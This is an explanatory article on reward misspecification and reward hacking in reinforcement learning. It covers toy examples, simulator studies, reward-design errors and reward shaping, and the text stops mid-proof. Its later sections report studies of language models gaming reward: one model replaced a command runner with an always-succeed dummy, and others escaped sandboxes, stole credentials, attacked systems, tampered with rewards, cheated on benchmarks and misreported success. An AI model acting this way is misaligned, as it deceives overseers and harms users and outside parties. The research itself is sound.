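# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning, and what normalising, clipping and regularising rewards can do about it

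## What a reward function is and how it can diverge from its purpose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots, play games and shape the behaviour of large language models, and in each case the designers must supply a reward function that stands in for what they want. If the function rewards something else, the agent can become skilled at the wrong thing. Researchers have seen this happen in simulators, games and language models.

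This mismatch is called reward misspecification. Practitioners who encounter it, or symptoms such as erratic training, often try one of three adjustments. Normalising rescales the rewards using statistics of the data. Clipping replaces every reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. Regularising adds a penalty to the training objective, usually for moving away from a trusted starting policy. Each adjustment limits a different kind of deviation, and how well it works against a misspecified reward depends on the kind it limits.

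### The learning loop

An agent's state is its situation at a given moment, and its action is what it does in that state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. During training, the agent repeatedly uses its policy to choose an action, and the reward function returns a number, the reward. The learning algorithm uses the rewards to estimate how well the action worked out, then updates the policy to raise or lower that action's probability.

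The algorithm maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, and not the reward of any single step. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected return. Many algorithms also train a network to predict the return from each state onward, and the numbers that network learns to match are its value targets.

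The size of the rewards also affects training. In policy-gradient methods, which include most reinforcement learning methods used for language models, the update for an action a in state s has the form (R − b)∇log π(a|s), where R is the reward, b is a baseline, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more probable. The difference R − b is called the advantage. Its sign determines whether the action becomes more or less likely, and an advantage of 50 produces an update ten times as large as an advantage of 5 would.

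### Rewards for language models

With language models, researchers commonly treat the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does. Each episode then has one step, so the discount has no effect. The reward is the hard part to specify, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer.

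Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) avoids this problem by learning the reward from people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next, they collect human preferences between replies and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling replies and rating each one with the reward model. The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

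Mathematics and programming allow a more direct method, in which a program checks the answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines such a verifiable reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as judged by a symbolic verifier or a suite of unit tests. A checker covers only what its author thought to check, so the paper's description of these rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy is too strong as a general rule. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a rule table and write out the resulting twelve-digit string, but the checker checks only the last pair. A reply can therefore earn full reward even if every other pair is wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, raise a similar worry about checkers that check only the final answer, since a lucky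 guess with invented reasoning scores as well as a valid derivation.

### Misspecification and reward hacking

The intended objective is what the designers want achieved. Researchers call it the true reward when an experiment can measure it. The proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. Wang and colleagues count a proxy as misspecified if it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Under this criterion, a proxy that doubles every intended reward is not misspecified, but one that ranks a bad outcome above a good one is, however small the difference in reward.

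In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) point out that real tasks have many requirements, often in conflict, so designers settle for a proxy that is easier to measure or optimise. They distinguish three ways such a proxy can be wrong. It can contain the right terms but give them the wrong relative weights (misweighting). It can use a different quantity for the same concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of commuting time (an ontological error). Or it can measure the right quantity over too small an area, such as traffic on highways but not on local streets (an error of scope).

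Misspecification is a property of the reward function and is present before training starts. Reward hacking is behaviour in which the policy scores well on the proxy reward but does badly by the intended objective. A weak agent can train on a badly misspecified reward without ever learning to exploit it.

How badly must the policy do before it counts as hacking? Skalse and colleagues avoid setting a level and define a possibility instead. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy value and lowers the true value:

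J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. This is a strong reason not to trust any imperfect proxy. But it helps little in judging a particular run, because nearly every run trains on a hackable reward and the definition doesn't cover whether training will find the bad policy.

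*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a threshold for reward hacking by comparing the trained policy with a base policy, here called the reference policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, which rules out absurd cases such as a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This threshold is useful in practice because, below it, the designers would have done better not to train at all. However, it depends on the choice of reference policy, and a policy that heavily exploits its reward but still beats a poor reference policy does not count as hacking.

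### A cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or make messes to get more reward for cleaning them up. The invented robot below has both faults. Its designers want a clean, undamaged room, but they reward it for the dirt it collects. It makes one choice among four options, so its return is a single reward.

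| Option | Proxy reward | Intended value | Reference-policy probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean carefully | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Clean hastily and break a vase | 12 | 2 | 0.19 |
| Tip the dirt out and collect it again | 100 | −5 | 0.01 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The reference policy cleans reasonably well, with an intended value of 0.60 × 10 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.01 × (−5) + 0.20 × 0 = 6.33. The best policy under the intended objective always cleans carefully and has a value of 10. The best policy under the proxy always tips the dirt out. It collects a proxy reward of 100, but its intended value is −5. This is below the reference policy's 6.33, so it counts as reward hacking under the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues.

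The two faults in this reward differ greatly in size. Tipping out the dirt earns ten times as much proxy reward as careful cleaning, and any engineer who saw it happen would notice. Breaking the vase earns only 2 points more than careful cleaning, compared with 90 more for tipping. Yet it lowers the intended value by 8 points, a little over half the 15 points lost by tipping. An engineer who removed only the tipping option would get a robot that breaks vases, with an intended value of 2, still below the reference.

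The larger fault would also be hard to see in advance. The reference policy chooses tipping with a probability of one in a hundred, so there is a 61 per cent chance that tipping never appears in fifty independent choices. Among the other three options, the correlation between the proxy and the intended value is about 0.59, which looks reasonably good, but it falls to 0.02 when tipping is included.

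### Tampering, and wrong goals from correct rewards

The robot that tips out its dirt games its reward function without altering the dirt counter, whereas a robot that rewrote the counter's software would be tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward, and excludes merely gaming a reward function. The agent may tamper with the function itself, including the human feedback that trains it, or with the information that reaches the function, as a robot would by holding a dusty card in front of its own sensor.

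Skalse and colleagues, however, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, arguing that a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a related distinction between a flawed reward and an environment with too few constraints, but acknowledges that it is fuzzy. The distinction helps designers decide whether to change what they reward or restrict what the agent can do. Clipping a counter's output, for example, does not protect against an agent that can write to the counter, since the agent can still set it to the highest value the clip allows.

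There is also some confusion over whether hacking requires misspecification, mostly because "the reward" can refer to different things. The introductory text *AI Safety 101* says it doesn't, because a perfect specification can have a buggy implementation. But if the proxy reward is the number the agent actually receives, rather than the formula in the design document, then a bug that changes the number is a mismatch like any other.

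Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, which can occur even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. The agent had learned to go right, which in training was indistinguishable from getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem without any change to the reward.

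Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation leave different evidence, although Wang and colleagues list the second among the synonyms and near relatives of the first. When a policy hacks its reward, the proxy score stays high while people who look at the behaviour object to it. A policy that has learned the wrong goal from a correct reward appears to behave well in training, but its score drops when the environment changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that kept following a misleading partner while its negative rewards accumulated. A single system can have both faults, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, and then correcting the reward fixes only one of them.

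### Three things "limiting deviation" can mean

An engineer who wants to limit "reward deviation" may have any of three quantities in mind.

*Reward spread* is how much the reward values vary. It is usually measured by their standard deviation, which anyone with a log of rewards can compute. Under the reference policy, the robot's proxy rewards average 9.28 with a standard deviation of 10.06, and about four fifths of the variance comes from the tipping option.

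Wang and colleagues define the *proxy gap* for each output as the true reward minus the proxy reward, that is, the intended value minus the reward given. For the robot, the gaps are 0, −10, −105 and 0, in the order of the table. Computing them requires the intended values, which a real training run does not have.

*Policy distance* is how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. The standard measure is the KL divergence between the probabilities that the two policies assign to actions, expressed in nats. Calculating it does not require rewards.

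A small spread in rewards doesn't mean that a reward function matches its purpose closely. The checker in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a reward of either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of its rewards can't exceed 0.5, but it still gives some wrong answers the full reward.

Normalising adjusts the spread after the reward function has returned its number and before the policy update. Engineers may apply it to rewards, value targets or advantages. In the same experiment, the training algorithm groups several replies to one prompt and divides their advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

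Clipping acts on the spread too, but only at the extremes, and it comes earlier in the loop: it changes each reward before the algorithm adds up the return. The clipped reward is in effect a new proxy, whose gap may be smaller or larger than the old one. Amodei and colleagues thought a cap might stop strategies with a low probability and an extreme payoff, but not a robot that closes its eyes so as to see no dirt. (Proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, has a clipping step of its own. That step limits how much a single update can gain from changing an action's probability, and it leaves the rewards alone.)

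Regularising acts on policy distance, and it enters through the objective. In RLHF the training algorithm maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as a guard against reward hacking, and adds that some recent work leaves it out.

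None of these operations uses the intended objective as an input, so none can directly reduce the gap between that objective and the proxy. Clipping can help if the proxy's worst errors are also its most extreme values, and a penalty on policy distance can help if those errors occur in behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. Tipping out the dirt meets both conditions, but breaking the vase meets neither, because its reward of 12 is not extreme and the reference policy does it about one time in five.

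## What agents learn from a misspecified reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

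The agent keeps looping because it maximises the return, in which small rewards add up. Suppose a target is worth 1 point and the boat hits one every ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever has a return of about 10.5. If the finish line were 200 steps away and nothing else on the course scored, finishing would need a bonus of about 78 points to match the return from circling. Capping individual rewards would not remove such a loop. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents looping for a small repeated reward in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

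### Nine misspecified rewards in four simulators

A single game can't show when a misspecified reward does harm, so Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxy rewards across four simulated environments. They trained policies on each proxy and measured the true reward those policies earned.

In the traffic environment, the policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous vehicles among cars that follow a model of human driving. In the COVID environment, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. The third environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. In the fourth environment, the policy decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

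The researchers used network size as their main proxy for capability, and varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In the table of their results, "weights", "concept" and "scope" stand for misweighting, ontological errors and errors of scope.

| Environment | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
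| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed in place of short commutes | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | Weights | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
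| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Counts health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them the fall was sudden: small networks behaved acceptably, but past a certain size the policy did something quite different, which raised the proxy and sharply lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions. They make extrapolation risky, since a series of small models that all behave well gives little warning about the next size up. (The paper also tries out some detectors for such policies, with mixed success.)

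Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights led to a fall, compared with three of the four that used the wrong concept. That fits the intuition that an underweighted term still pushes the agent in the right direction, but nine cases are too few to establish a rule. Five in nine is also not an estimate of how often real rewards fail, because the researchers chose these proxies to study failure.

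The result also depends on what the experimenter varies. The table classes the Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement as harmless, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward moved with the proxy at first and then declined. In the traffic environment, they rounded the policy's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. Increasing the amount of random testing in the COVID simulator, which gives the policy more information about the epidemic, had a similar but slight effect.

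Some of these failures look worse than others. The larger COVID policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They scored badly only because the true reward also includes a penalty for the political damage of restricting people before the danger is visible. The larger glucose policies reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. This might still be the better treatment for a patient with good insurance. The researchers chose the "true" reward in these experiments, and in the glucose case reasonable people could choose the proxy instead.

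A proxy reward based on the wrong concept can turn out to be harmless, as in Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The researchers took the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points in the game, so both rewards rose together. Even here, some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, which let them collect the proxy reward without flying.

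### The car that never merges

The clearest of the nine cases is the traffic one that substitutes speed for commuting time. Cars on a ramp must merge onto a busy highway, and the learned policy controls some of them. The designers want a short average commute but reward a high average speed, which seems equivalent.

A small network learns to merge onto the highway, which slows traffic slightly. A larger network learns to stop its car on the ramp, so the cars already on the highway can speed up because they no longer have to make room. These cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so the average speed rises even though the people in the stopped car don't reach their destination.

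Average speed can rise even as the average commute gets longer. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 3 kilometres to go. If the ramp car merges and all eleven travel at 25 metres per second, the average commute is 120 seconds. If the ramp car stops, the other ten can travel at 30 metres per second, and the average speed of all eleven rises to 27.3 (300/11). Ten commutes fall to 100 seconds, but the eleventh car is still on the ramp when the episode ends. With the same average speed, the average commute is 145 seconds if the episode lasts ten minutes and 200 seconds if it lasts twenty.

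A stationary car can lower the average speed only so far, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its delay grows for as long as it waits. Average speed, the proxy, therefore caps the penalty for long delays, which are the harm the designers care about. The proxy reward also rises from 25 to 27.3, the sort of gain an engineer hopes to see from a larger network, so it gives no sign of the problem.

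### Why a good correlation is not enough

Pan and colleagues tested whether these proxies were simply poor ones, and whether a proxy that tracks the true reward closely would be safe. For each network size, they took one policy from the first 1 per cent of training and another from the point where the proxy reward was highest. They ran each policy 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across the runs.

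The correlation was positive in most cases, but hacking still occurred. The correlation was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, though still high. Only the merging case had a negative correlation, so it is a poor illustration of the paper's general finding, even though the paper presents it first.

A correlation between the proxy and the true objective describes only the situations that one policy gets into. Early in training the policy acts almost at random, and in ordinary situations speed and short commutes may well go together. Optimisation then moves the policy towards situations where the proxy is high, including any where it is high for the wrong reason, and the early correlation need not hold there. The cleaning robot's correlation collapsed in the same way once the calculation included tipping out the dirt.

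The correlation between proxy and true rewards gives some warning of hacking. The paper's appendix reports that the most highly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated ones showed the most. An engineer who can measure the true reward on a sample of runs should do so repeatedly during training, because a good result at the start doesn't show that the proxy will still be reliable at the end.

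### How people write the wrong reward

Pan and colleagues misspecified their rewards on purpose. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people do this by accident. They first surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could on a small task, and offered a bonus for the ten best results.

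The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise matches the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97 per cent of participants chose a more elaborate reward to try to help the agent learn.

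The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the real task as the best policy for the simple reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the submissions passed, but only 47 per cent passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of these experts submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some versions of a task on a four-by-four or six-by-six grid. A participant who saw only easy layouts would have had no reason to suspect the error.

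The most common cause was that participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a reward to match, as 83 per cent of the 30 did. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, although the ranking looks sensible. When the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before becoming thirsty. If it becomes thirsty first, it loses a point on every step back to the water that it spends hungry and thirsty. At the water it collects 0.3 on almost every step, without that risk. Only 30 per cent of participants said anything to suggest that they had considered how rewards accumulate, which is also what kept OpenAI's boat in its lagoon.

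Trial and error can also lead people to overfit their rewards. Of the participants who tried more than one reward, 22 submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of these 22 (68 per cent) had overfitted, meaning that they had already tried a reward that did much better than their final choice when the researchers ran both with standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 over training with one such algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

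In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents performed. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. An engineer who edits a reward until the training curve improves may be fitting the reward to a particular discount factor or learning rate, without learning much about whether it describes the task.

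The study covers one toy problem and one hour of work, and a team that spends months on a reward will catch mistakes that these participants missed. But the participants had an exact measure of success to check against, which most real projects lack.

### The goblin reward

The same problem occurs in products built on large language models. *AI Finds A Way* uses case studies to argue that training on internet-scale data has not removed the problem and can make it worse. OpenAI has published an unusually complete account of one case, in which it took months to find the cause of a trivial unwanted behaviour.

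After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which didn't seem alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company noticed that the words were concentrated in conversations with users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". These conversations accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so the rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of other conversations.

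The prompt explained some of this but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, gave the outputs with creatures higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. The designers wanted playfulness but unintentionally rewarded something that often went with it, and the model learned to produce the latter because it was the easiest way to score well.

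The habit then escaped. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of creatures rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company describes a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning made the words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. This made the words more common still. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

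Correcting the reward did not immediately stop the behaviour. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered mentions of the creatures from its training data. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy mode, had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI used a prompt instruction to suppress such mentions in Codex, its coding agent.

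This is the company's own reconstruction, and it doesn't include the most direct test, which would be to train the same model again without the reward. The figure of 76.2 per cent is the share of datasets in which creature words scored higher, and doesn't measure how much higher. Still, the concentration in Nerdy conversations, the bias in the reward and the parallel rise during training all point to the same cause. A small, steady preference in an ordinary-looking reward was enough to cause the rise without any metric spiking or evaluation collapsing, which is troubling for anyone who monitors training.

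### Whether hacking spreads to worse behaviour

A model's preference for goblins can spread beyond the prompt for which it was rewarded, and a habit of cheating might spread in the same way. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that tested this. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They considered this a plausible picture of a real training run at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent hacking.

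The model learned to hack its reward, and outside training it did much worse than cheat on tests. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it escaped from its sandbox, took credentials it had no right to and attacked both the organisation's systems and outsiders' to get an answer key. It would tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making bioweapons when a grader appeared to reward it. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out an unauthorised attack. However, the trained model appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or without a high-scoring way to misbehave. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of sabotage of safety research.

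An earlier Anthropic study found that learning to hack rewards drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Earlier studies had first trained their models on documents describing the available hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov skipped this step, and the models still discovered hacks on their own. In one environment, designed so that no single trick would always work, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands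 with a dummy that always reports success. It often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning beforehand.

After training, both models attempted hacks much more often on tests held back from training, including one in which a model can cheat at chess. When a hack took some searching, though, they often tried one idea and gave up. On six tests of wider misalignment from the earlier Anthropic study, misalignment scores were around zero before and after training, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both times. To try to provoke wider misalignment, the researchers added a prompt partway through training that condemned reward hacking in the strongest terms, so that each further hack would also be an act of disobedience. The hacking rate dipped and then recovered, and no wider misalignment appeared.

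They favour the explanation that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, without developing a general drive for reward or changing character. They also acknowledge other possible explanations. Nearly all their environments involved software engineering, their training may have been too short or badly tuned, and Kimi was hard to train. The models are probably not immune to broad misalignment, because both develop it after supervised training on bad examples.

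In both results from 2026, hacking spread to new situations where there was a score to win, and behaviour changed little where there wasn't. The results differ in how far the models would go for the score. Anthropic put its model into simulations with credentials to steal and outside systems to attack, while Yudelson and Ivanov report no comparable test, so the models' opportunities may explain part of the difference. Larger models, more realistic environments or more training may explain the rest. For someone planning a training run, the cautious assumption is that a model will learn more from a hackable environment than the one hack it contains, though how much more is still unknown.

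Ordinary audits may not show what a given model has learned. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment that severe.

Hacking can also spread between agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of the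 agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing. Developers who catch a hack therefore have to remove it from what other agents can read, as well as withhold the reward.

### How often current models hack

By mid-2025 reward hacking had become common enough to distort evaluations. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Instructions made little difference in METR results reproduced by Rogero. The hacking rate was 80 per cent with the original prompt, 70 per cent when "Please do not reward hack" was added, and 95 per cent when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

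High rates continued into 2026. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 per cent of its task attempts in an early version of one METR benchmark. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit this when asked. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, puts the number of models at five and dates the finding to July 2026.

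These figures come mostly from tests that offered a tempting shortcut, so they don't show how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. In real coding sessions that Rogero also cites, the research organisation Transluce found that agents often exaggerated their success and evaded review, but it classed just under 2 per cent of sessions as severe.

The newest models do considerably better on at least one independent test. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs with cheating averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures for four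 models with others from the same test, taken from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
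| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

A low rate of cheating may partly reflect a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a deliberate temptation to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same score. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The results suggest that the improvement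 from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 is real, since the rate fell even without the extra line, but that a benchmark figure can understate how often the model cheats elsewhere.

Studies disagree on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero finds agreement that their hacks are more sophisticated, but not that they are more frequent. Cursor's study found that stronger models generally hacked more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which sets tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, found the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, more capable models hacked less. Models that behave well on standard tasks may also start to hack when the tasks get harder, so a model can look honest because the test was easy.

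These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability as Pan and colleagues did by enlarging the network while keeping the reward fixed. A company that releases a stronger model has usually changed its training environments, graders and safety training too, and any of these changes could lower the rate while greater capability raised it. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward misbehaviour. If that is right, the low rates of late 2026 result from work on the rewards, and a team that trains an equally capable model on carelessly designed rewards should not expect to match them.

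## Checking whether a change to the reward changes the best policy

Before altering a misspecified reward, an engineer can check on paper whether the alteration could change the best policy. The engineer ranks all policies by their expected return, J(π), under the original reward and again under the altered one. If the ranking stays the same, so does the best policy; otherwise, the best policy may change.

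Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant c does not change the best policy. A return is a sum of rewards, so each policy's expected return J(π) becomes cJ(π), and the policies stay in the same order. If the cleaning robot's rewards are halved to 5, 6, 50 and 0, tipping out the dirt is still the best option. This argument requires c to stay fixed, so it does not cover a factor based on running statistics, which changes during training.

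*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) limits the result to learning without regularisation. With a penalty on KL divergence, maximising c × (expected reward) − β × KL is equivalent to maximising (expected reward) − (β/c) × KL. Doubling the rewards therefore halves the effective penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which can change the best policy under the whole objective.

### Potential-based shaping

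Engineers often add rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to four states in a row with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each move between states and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward now gives the agent 2 points and a step back loses it 1, so it gains a point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can collect more points by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

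Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. In Klassen's example the four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3, so going forward and back costs 2 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

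The theorem is that adding F to the reward never changes which policies are optimal. To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses over three steps from a starting state s₀:

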